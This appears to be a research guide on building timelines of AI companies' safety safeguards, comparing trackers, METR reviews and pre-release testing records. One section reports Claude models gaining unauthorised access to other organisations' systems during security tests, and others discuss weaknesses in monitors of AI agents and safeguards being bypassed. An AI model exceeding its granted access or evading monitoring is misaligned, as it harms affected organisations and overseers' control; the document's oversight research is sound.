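- AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ calculations), along with its energy use and carbon emissions. It disclosed none of these in 2025.
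- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named none in 2025.
- Meta had described permitted, restricted and prohibited behaviours for Llama 2, but did not do so for Llama 4.
- OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how it detected misuse and when it warned, suspended or banned users. Its card for o3 says much less about enforcement.

The last two matter most for a timeline of safeguards. The entry should give an end date for the disclosure but leave the safeguard's end date open.

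A researcher tracking one safeguard doesn't need to rescore all 100 indicators. They can write one definition and apply it to each company's reports from both years. The same people should score both years. In 2025, two members of the index team scored every item independently and disagreed on 138 of 1,300, or about 11%. If a researcher compares their own scores for one year with the official scores for another, disagreements like these could look like changes in company practice.

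### SaferAI's change of evidence

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported scores for six companies, from 2.2 out of 5 for Anthropic to zero for xAI. The next ratings, in July 2025, were percentages based on 65 criteria in four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the measures meant to reduce a risk) and risk governance.

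Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI assessed all publicly available documents in 2024, including system cards and research, but only safety frameworks in 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) wrongly described the 2024 ratings as "the same analysis" applied to earlier frameworks. xAI can't have had an earlier framework to assess, since it dated its first draft February 2025.

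The change makes the two sets of scores hard to compare, although SaferAI had good reasons for it. Frameworks are formal commitments to continuing practices, while a research paper may describe something a company tried once. Some companies also publish far more than others, which could bias a broad assessment in their favour.

Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 equals 44%. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gave Anthropic's new score as 35% and reported that Meta had risen from 14% to 22%. Semafor wrote that Google DeepMind had previously scored twice as much as Meta, so its score must have been about 28%. In SaferAI's later paper, Google DeepMind's score was 20%.

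Anthropic and Google DeepMind could have lost these points without weakening anything. In 2022, for example, Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for risks that nobody has listed in advance. Under the 2025 rules, a company gets credit for such red-teaming only if its framework includes it. Meta's rise is more likely to reflect a real change, at least in what the company wrote down, because narrowing the evidence can't raise a score. But new criteria can, so the eight points don't measure how much Meta improved.

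SaferAI's treatment of revisions during the 2025 study is a much better basis for comparison. When xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks, the researchers scored the new versions against the same criteria, so a reader can trace the points each company lost to specific changes in the text. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 listed the evidence it would use to monitor its safeguards after release, such as misuse incidents and continued testing. Version 3.0 referred only to "post-market monitoring", and the company's score for monitoring fell. xAI lost points after it dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

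Small differences deserve little attention. Anthropic scored 35% in July and 34% in the later paper, possibly because the researchers rechecked all companies for consistency whenever one revised its framework. The paper also gives G42, an Emirati company, a governance score of 38% in its results and 42% in its discussion.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has changed its index less drastically, but no two editions are the same:

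| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 42 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 |

The number of indicators for 2024 comes from the United Nations University, the figure of 33 from Stelling and colleagues, and the numbers of companies and reviewers for Summer 2025 from the Future of Life Institute's newsletter (2025). The other figures come from the reports themselves.

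The average score fell from 1.56 in Winter 2025 to 1.27 in Summer 2026. Mistral joined the index with the lowest score. Without Mistral, the average would have been 1.39, so its arrival accounts for about two fifths of the fall.

The two indicators that FLI added in 2026 do not seem to explain the rest. Both are in the Current Harms domain, where grades rose for four of the eight continuing companies and fell for only two. In Risk Assessment, which kept the same six indicators, grades fell for six of the eight. Z.ai fell from a D+ to an F.

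Changes in company conduct, new flagship models and harsher grading could all have contributed to the change in scores. Two reviewers also left the panel after Winter 2025 and one joined. FLI could measure the effect of this turnover by publishing the average change in grades among the six reviewers who graded both editions, which would not reveal any reviewer's individual grades.

DeepSeek shows how far a score can move without clear evidence that a company has adopted or dropped a safeguard. It scored 0.37 in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition, 1.02 in Winter 2025 and 0.47 in the following edition, so its grade went from F to D and back to F. The progress the institute highlighted in Winter 2025 was that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about risks and the company had contributed to standards. Reviewers for that edition also commended Chinese companies for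 practices that domestic regulation required.

Answering FLI's questions can also improve a company's ranking. FLI's press release on the Summer 2025 edition, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, attributes OpenAI's rise to second place partly to the information it shared for the index. It also credits OpenAI with publishing its whistleblowing policy, which, unlike sharing information with FLI, belongs in a timeline.

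### Why trackers disagree about Meta

SaferAI's 2025 study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch scores of 5% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind. They explain that SaferAI scored only explicit commitments in frameworks, while other trackers also consider evidence such as research and model cards.

Meta's framework had the most explicit commitments on risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could cause a catastrophe. It was also more detailed about monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's framework relied more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". It still scored higher than Meta's on risk treatment (27% to 20%), but lower on the other three dimensions.

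Nearly half of the gap between the two companies on AI Lab Watch came from risk assessment, where Google DeepMind scored 29% and Meta 1%. About another quarter came from safety research, which SaferAI doesn't score. The trackers could agree on every fact about the two companies and still produce these results. Meta had written a relatively specific policy, and Google DeepMind had done more of the work that AI Lab Watch looks for.

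### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how each agency combined the categories into a rating, and divided the disagreement into three parts:

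| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies assess the same subject with different indicators | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies cover different subjects | 38% |
| Weight | Agencies differ on how much each subject matters | 6% |

For example, one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits, which is a difference in measurement. If only one of them considers lobbying, they differ in scope.

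All three kinds of disagreement occur among AI trackers. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch treat safety research differently, which is a difference in scope. Scores for bug bounties can differ because of measurement. The 2025 transparency index gives Anthropic no point for its bounty because the company doesn't disclose key terms, but Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments gave it full marks for encouraging outside reports. Someone building a timeline from these two results without checking what each measured could wrongly record that Anthropic dropped its bounty in 2025.

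Comparing scores for model-weight security could lead to the opposite mistake. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of 16 companies zero for 2024, while Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 disclosed their security measures in 2025. These figures don't show that security measures spread during the year, because the companies and indicators differ, and Wan and colleagues say that their own project led some companies to make new disclosures.

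The ESG percentages can't simply be applied to AI trackers, which cover far too few companies for the same statistical method. However, AI Lab Watch's weights can be tested. If all seven of its categories had counted equally in July 2025, Anthropic would have scored 26% instead of 27%, Google DeepMind 20% instead of 21% and OpenAI 15% instead of 17%. No other company's score would have changed by more than about a point. Dropping the research category, a change of scope, would lower Anthropic's score by about six points, so in this one case at least, the choice of what to include matters more than the weights.

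Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect". An agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others, and this explained 15% of the variation in category scores. FLI's reviewers could show the same effect, since one reviewer can grade a company in several domains.

### What a correlation between five companies can show

SaferAI's 2025 study and the AI Safety Index have five companies in common:

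| Company | SaferAI | FLI, Winter 2025 | FLI, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 1.10 (5th) | 1.32 (4th) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| xAI | 16% (5th) | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (5th) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

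ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies. For Winter 2025, Meta's ranks differ by two, and Google DeepMind's and xAI's by one each. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. For Summer 2026 they add up to 2, so ρ is 0.9.

Winter 2025 is the fairer comparison because SaferAI scored frameworks from that year. The table uses the same SaferAI scores for both editions, and the correlation is higher for 2026 only because Meta and xAI changed places in FLI's ranking. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the two trackers agreed more about the same evidence.

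Five companies are too few to conclude much. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 would give a correlation of at least 0.7, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well about 12% of the time. They would reach 0.9 about 4% of the time. The result also depends on small differences in score. If Google DeepMind had scored two percentage points more with SaferAI, it would have overtaken Meta and the Winter 2025 correlation would have been 0.9 instead of 0.7.

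Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second on both measures, but the rankings provide little evidence about the order of the other three.

### Agreement that is not independent

The calculation above assumes that the rankings are related only through the companies' merits, but FLI draws on both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch for parts of its index. The link to SaferAI was closer in the Summer 2025 report, which FLI says included SaferAI's own grades for safety frameworks. In the Summer 2026 edition, the four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain still have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions.

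Only one of the six domains overlaps with SaferAI. Removing that domain from the Summer 2026 scores would leave the five companies in the same order, so the overlap alone doesn't produce the correlation of 0.9. The trackers could also agree because both rely on what companies disclose about themselves.

Trackers can also reach different verdicts from the same evidence. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute already used the four dimensions as its indicators, and its reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+. SaferAI scored the two almost equally. The reviewers may have weighted the dimensions differently, or their overall view of each company may have influenced their grades, as the rater effect would suggest.

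Trackers can also have ties to the companies they score. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which ranked third of the twelve in their study. This tie doesn't make the score wrong, and they published their reasons for every criterion so that readers can check it.

Tracing each tracker's entry back to its source shows whether the entries in a timeline rest on separate evidence. If FLI and SaferAI both credit a company with a commitment and cite the same paragraph of its framework, the timeline has one piece of evidence for that commitment. A staff survey or an outside tester's report confirming the commitment would add a second.

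## Telling announced safeguards from implemented ones

Extra evidence helps only if it concerns the stage a researcher wants to establish. Five documents that repeat a company's promise still show only that the company made it. To show that the company kept the promise, a researcher needs evidence about a particular model or system at a particular time, and every kind of evidence can mislead:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
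|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The company announced or specified the safeguard | The rule may apply only above a threshold that no model has reached |
| System card that names the safeguard | The company reports using it for that model | The company wrote the card, and it describes the day of release |
| Test by outsiders with access | The safeguard existed when they tested it | They may have seen only part of the system |
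| Audit | The safeguard matched its description on a date or over a period | The company often chooses what the auditors examine |
| Incident | A safeguard failed or was missing in one place | The failure may concern a different safeguard, and companies that search harder find more |
| Whistleblower's or other insider's account | Facts that the company left out of its documents | One person sees only part of a company, and practices may have changed since |

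The threshold problem is common because most safety frameworks make safeguards conditional. A company might promise strong protection against weapons misuse only if its tests show that a model could help someone build weapons. If the tests don't show this, the company can comply with its framework without implementing the protection. A timeline should mark such a safeguard as "not triggered" rather than as adopted or absent.

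Audits of AI safeguards are rare, but companies that sell online services often hire accountants to write a SOC 2 report on their security. In a Type 1 report, the accountants judge the design of the company's controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. Most public evidence about AI safeguards is closer to Type 1, because it describes a model at release.

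### Decoupling

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation formally adopts a policy but doesn't change its everyday practice. John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), arguing that schools, hospitals and other organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and that an organisation without them looks negligent. But these structures often conflict with one another or get in the way of the work, so organisations keep them on paper and let staff work much as before. Organisations also keep their goals vague, avoid close inspection and rely on a general assumption of good faith.

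In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied large US companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares. Some never followed through, and this was more likely where the top executives had more power over the board. The researchers could compare the announcements with the spending because share purchases appear in a company's accounts, but most AI safeguards leave no such public record.

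In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a second form, in which an organisation faithfully carries out a policy that does little to achieve its purpose. They expected this form to become more common as outside scrutiny made it harder to ignore a policy altogether.

Decoupling doesn't have to involve dishonesty. Readers can't identify it from public documents alone, because a company that follows its framework may not disclose the evidence that it does.

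### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. xAI's framework was still a draft at that point. In February the company had planned to issue an updated version within three months, but the finished framework did not come out until 20 August. xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised public transparency about how they carried out their safety measures, with exceptions for sensitive information.

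xAI may have tested Grok 4 without publishing the results. KnowTechie, a technology news site, reported that the company said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but also cited a tester who claimed that the model had no meaningful safety controls. Both claims are weak evidence, because xAI did not release its results and the tester was anonymous. Some of the public criticism came from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with xAI, but anyone could check their central complaint that Grok 4 had no system card.

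In August, xAI said that Grok 4 might have dangerous biological and chemical capabilities and that the company had deployed filters against weapons-related misuse. According to Zach Stein-Perlman's post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, xAI did not explain what the filters were or how well they worked. Stein-Perlman doubted xAI's claims because the model still answered some direct questions about a chemical weapon, but he acknowledged that xAI might have intended the filters to be narrow.

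The filters therefore count as reported in use from August 2025. xAI may have had them at launch, but outsiders can't tell from this evidence. There is stronger evidence that xAI released the model weeks before telling the public that the model needed safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4 and an unnoticed gap

Anthropic has documented switching on a safeguard it had promised. Its policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that might substantially help people make certain weapons. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had activated these protections for Claude Opus 4 and published a report describing them. It released Claude Sonnet 4 the same day without them because it judged that model to be below the threshold. A tracker's entry for this safeguard therefore has to name the model as well as the company.

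Anthropic kept its promise, but eight days before activating the safeguards it had narrowed that promise by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to stop. Stein-Perlman presumed that the company could not meet the old standard, although Anthropic's stated reason was that the risks did not warrant that standard. Whatever the reason, Anthropic reported meeting the revised standard, not the one it had published in March.

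Stein-Perlman also wrote in August 2025 that some companies' protections seemed adequate if enabled, but that it was unclear whether they were always on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap, which the company had not noticed earlier, must have begun by mid-September 2025, within four months of the Opus 4 announcement.

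A timeline based on announcements would show protection throughout that period. A survey would probably not have revealed the gap either, because an honest employee could have answered that the classifiers were running. Before changing an entry, a researcher would need to check which models and uses the gap affected.

### Practice ahead of policy

Companies sometimes act before their policies require it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published on 28 October 2025, assessed whether the company's deployed models might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described the report as practice for possible future obligations and released it with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

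Anthropic did not add regular risk reports to its policy until 24 February 2026, almost four months after the pilot. Relying only on policy texts would therefore date the practice too late, but counting the pilot as full adoption would date it too early, because one report does not establish a regular practice. The risk reports Anthropic issued in February 2026 and on 14 August are more convincing evidence, since their timing is roughly in line with its promise to publish one every three to six months.

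### Whether the tests support the conclusion

When a safeguard depends on a test result, a poor test can prevent it from taking effect. Stein-Perlman started AI Safety Claims, a website that examines this problem by comparing the tests companies report with the conclusions they draw from them. He summarised his findings on models from the first half of 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

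His main complaint was that companies did not explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI, for example, reported four biology tests for its o3 model. The model did well on the first, which OpenAI acknowledged was becoming too easy to be informative. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for dangerous capability, without saying what result would have led it to conclude otherwise. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human performance.

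The other complaint concerned elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it too few tools or attempts. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. This showed that Meta's tests could not support its conclusion, although it did not reveal a dangerous model. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

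Some readers disagreed with parts of this. One asked who decides what counts as a good test. Another thought Anthropic's high thresholds were defensible because tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as remembering a long project. That reader's point was that a model could beat experts on a test and still be of little help to an attacker. This is a reasonable objection to treating high scores as proof of danger, but it doesn't explain why companies leave out how they interpret the scores.

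A timeline should treat "the company tested the model" and "the company showed that the model needed no safeguards" as separate claims, because a system card can be good evidence for the first and very poor evidence for the second.

### What METR found behind Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews offer a rare chance to compare a company's public case with what outsiders thought after seeing more information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low.

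Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds this case from claims that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that serious misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. But Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had an unknown and pervasive form of misalignment.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

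Researchers usually allow for safeguards that a company has but doesn't mention. In this case, however, the undisclosed information made a disclosed safeguard look worse. Researchers who use any score based on public text to estimate conduct should therefore allow for errors in both directions.

A "low risk" rating is also poor evidence of good safeguards. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe would get the same rating with no safeguards. If the rating rests mainly on limited capabilities, it will become less reliable as models improve, even if the company maintains every safeguard.

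METR also reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research and development, meaning the risk from AI that takes over research work. It agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all three reviews, but had different reservations each time:

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | The evidence in the report was inadequate |
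| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Only the internal version of the report | The case for low risk rested mainly on limited capabilities |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August report | A private version and extensive non-public data | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

A tracker with one yes-or-no indicator for "outside reviewer agreed" would record these reviews the same way. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", so companies can also misread missing data in their own records.

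The November finding shows that a safeguard's recorded status can depend on where a company sets a threshold. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But if those models had crossed the early warning threshold, a researcher could not safely record the measures tied to it as "not triggered".

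The reviews also have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described theirs as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process. METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, but it published less evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list important evidence it could not discuss, but readers have to trust its judgement of that evidence.

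It would also be unfair to mark Anthropic down for these findings without considering that METR could criticise the company's monitoring because Anthropic let it see the internal report. Nobody has published a comparable review of xAI or DeepSeek, so a ranking that counted only known weaknesses would favour them. Assessments that cover several companies at once are fairer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside companies, included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

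### Incidents and insiders

An incident can show that a safeguard failed, but trackers need to identify which one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products, which is normal for such tests. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that the tests' isolation failed, but they provide little evidence about the safeguards on released models.

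The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only after discovering a missed set of transcripts in August while preparing files for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic found the fourth case because an outside body had asked to see the evidence, and no score for the external review itself would capture that benefit.

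Companies can revise their account of an incident, so a timeline should record the incident separately from the company's explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. According to the list, Anthropic wrote to Congress that a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained the incidents, and later walked the letter back.

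xAI had an incident that is easy to misuse as evidence. On the day it claimed that criminals could not steal its models, news broke that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. This is a good reason to doubt the company's general care with data. It doesn't show that anyone could have taken the model itself.

Insiders can reveal things that no incident has exposed, but some accounts are more specific than others. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Benton's safety work at Anthropic makes this an informed opinion about incentives, but it doesn't establish whether a particular safeguard was running on a particular date. For that, a researcher needs a claim that the company could disprove if it were false, ideally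 backed by an internal document. Benton also wrote of plans to join METR, so anyone who cites both Benton and METR should disclose the connection.

### In use, but does it work?

A company can implement a safeguard that doesn't work well, which is Bromley and Powell's second form of decoupling. METR has tested systems that monitor AI agents inside a company for misbehaviour, and these tests provide evidence on both whether a safeguard has been implemented and how well it works. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, had also found new vulnerabilities.

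These exercises are good evidence that both companies had monitoring systems, so the safeguard counts as externally checked. They also show that the systems had weaknesses, but not which company's monitoring was better, because METR tested different systems at different times, and skilled attackers with three weeks and inside access will usually find weaknesses. It would be more informative to know how quickly each company fixed the problems and whether a second test found fewer.

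A yes-or-no entry is too crude to record how well a safeguard works, as government testing of released models shows. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the expert time this took rose from minutes to several hours between two models released six months apart. Both models would have scored zero on an indicator for "unbroken safeguards", so the improvement would not have shown up.

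Testing a model with and without its safeguards helps show what they contribute. Suppose two companies each report that their model completes 4% of a set of dangerous tasks with safeguards on. Without safeguards, the first model completes 60% and the second still completes 4%. The first company has evidence that its safeguards work on those tasks, but the second has evidence only that its model is weak at them.

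*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for publishing both results. Readers need the first to tell how much danger there would be if the safeguards failed, and the second to tell whether the safeguards would be good enough for a more capable model. Meta's report on Muse Spark partly does this by rating the model's chemical and biological risk both with and without safeguards. But those ratings are Meta's own, and they are less useful than the results behind them.

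### What written promises are worth

One view is that written commitments matter even before anyone has tested them, because outsiders can check a precise promise. Anthropic's policy, for example, set a deadline for its tests, and the company disclosed that it once missed the deadline by three days. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, with fines for breaches, so commitments that once had no legal force can now be the basis of a case.

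Written policies are also much easier to compare than conduct. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it adopted the best practices already found among its peers. A company could therefore improve its framework without waiting for anyone to invent a new safeguard.

A policy adopted for show can also be enforced later. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett described an American primary school where accountability rules had meant little in practice until a new principal began to enforce them. Teachers resisted, and the change caused considerable turmoil, but the principal could use rules that already existed. A regulator or a new chief executive could likewise begin to enforce a neglected safety framework.

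The opposing view is that what companies publish is a poor guide to what they do. METR's October review and Anthropic's unnoticed gap both support this view. Stein-Perlman argues that companies' plans for misalignment are mostly so vague that the companies will be able to claim compliance even if they act unsafely. Enforcement could make this worse if companies respond by promising less, since they can't breach commitments they haven't made.

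Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic included the removal of unilateral commitments from its safety policy and the lack of binding rules on internal use in its separate compliance framework. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company's record looks better when judged by actions that required sacrifice, and pointed to its strong biological safeguards, the delayed release of its Mythos model and its support for Senate Bill 53. Mowshowitz agreed that these had required large sacrifices, but thought that other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases.

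Actions that require a company to give something up are good evidence, and a tracker that covers only frameworks will miss most of them. But the company chooses which actions to list, and acting once does not commit it to doing the same again. Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but that flexibility also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company broke a commitment.

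Written commitments are better used as a list of things to check. A high score for a framework is a reason to expect that outsiders can tell whether the company follows it, but only weak evidence that the company does.

### A recording sheet

A simple spreadsheet can separate announced safeguards from implemented ones if each row contains only one claim. It should have a column for the model, because companies apply safeguards to some models and not others. When the exact date is unknown, the date column should give a range or an earliest or latest possible date.

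The confidence rating applies to the claim at the stage given. It is high if anyone can verify the claim or an outsider with access has confirmed it, medium if the company gave specific details for a named model, and low if the company only asserted it. Researchers can depart from these rules for a good reason. For example, Google DeepMind gave no evidence for its claim that it had reached the second of five security levels, but Stein-Perlman still found the claim entirely credible.

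| Claim | Model or system | Date | Source | Adoption stage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish regular risk reports | Models its policy covers | 24 February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Specified | High |
| Anthropic activated Level 3 protections | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Anthropic's activation report | Reported in use | Medium |
| xAI filtered weapons-related answers | Grok 4 | On or before 27 August 2025 | xAI, quoted by Stein-Perlman | Reported in use | Low |
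| Anthropic monitored its AI agents | Internal agents | On or before 26 March 2026 | METR | Externally checked | High |
| OpenAI monitored its AI agents | Internal agents | On or before 22 October 2026 | METR | Externally checked | High |

The last two rows record only that the monitoring existed. A claim that it would catch most serious misbehaviour needs a separate row, and METR's findings would justify low confidence in that claim for both companies.

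## A worked timeline of outside testing before release, 2023 to 2026

Defensible dates for the adoption of outside testing before release so far range from July 2023 to "not yet". Fixing the definition and the list of companies can narrow that range. This example covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so three companies make a majority. It ends on 3 June 2026, the evidence cut-off for the latest AI Safety Index.

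### Fixing the definition

A company's own staff don't count as outside testers, but part-owners and part-owned companies are harder to classify. OpenAI's testers for GPT-5 included the AI red team at Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Meta's testers for Muse Spark included Scale AI, and Meta had bought about 49% of Scale in June 2025. The example doesn't count Microsoft or Scale AI as outside testers. This doesn't affect the result for either developer, because other organisations also tested those models.

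Testers also need access to the model itself before release. Safety filters can hide what a model is able to do, so the example records the level of access separately. It does not require access without filters, because that would exclude the UK and US AI safety institutes' test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the institutes tested the model with its safeguards in place, and their detailed public report makes this one of the best-documented tests of the period.

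Here, "release" means general availability of the finished model. Companies often publish previews first, and outside testing during a public preview counts as testing before release. For example, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro called "Preview 05-06". The public could already use previews of that model, and by 12 June 2025 a Stanford benchmark included a score for an earlier one.

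Some outside work doesn't count as a developer adopting outside testing. METR evaluated two DeepSeek models without the company's involvement, so this isn't evidence of DeepSeek's practices. METR also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and advised OpenAI on its methods for testing gpt-oss. Both are useful, but reviewing a company's report or methods is a different safeguard from testing its model.

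The remaining choices are whether the tests must cover severe risks, whether one model is enough, and how independent the testers must be. The example uses four definitions:

| Definition | What the company must have done |
|---|---|
| Loose | Let outsiders test at least one new model before release, for any risk |
| Identified | Let a named outside organisation test at least one new model for a stated severe risk, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
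| Routine | Met the identified definition for at least two flagship models in a row, with no gap since |
| Independent | Met the identified definition with a tester that has no financial, governance or commercial ties to the company |

The company's own statement is enough for the first three, because requiring outside confirmation would confuse the practice with the quality of the evidence for it. The final table records outside confirmation in a separate column.

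### Five companies in four editions

The Future of Life Institute has included outside testing in every edition of its index. Its grading sheets give these testers for each company's flagship model, with some details from the companies' survey answers:

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: UK and US institutes, METR | Claude Opus 4: UK and US institutes, Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5: UK institute, Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.7: UK institute |
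| OpenAI | o1-preview: METR, Apollo Research, unnamed experts | o3: five organisations | GPT-5: nine organisations | GPT-5.5: seven organisations |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro: unnamed groups | Gemini 2.5 Pro: unnamed groups | Gemini 2.5 Pro: unnamed groups | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta | Llama 3.1: unnamed experts, role unclear | Llama 4: none reported | Llama 4: not mentioned | Muse Spark: eight organisations |
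| xAI | Grok-2: Surge, Scale | Grok 3: none reported | Grok 4: unnamed testers | Grok 4.1: not specified |

Three of the testers on these lists changed their names. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, its US counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the security firm Pattern Labs became Irregular. Software that compared the lists by name alone would mistakenly record three testers leaving and three new ones arriving.

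The number of testers is a poor measure of how much testing took place. Anthropic's list shrank from three organisations to one, but the UK institute tested Opus 4.7 for both cyber capabilities and behaviour related to misalignment. When an organisation is missing from a list, the developer may not have chosen to leave it out. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but decided not to evaluate it directly, because METR had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

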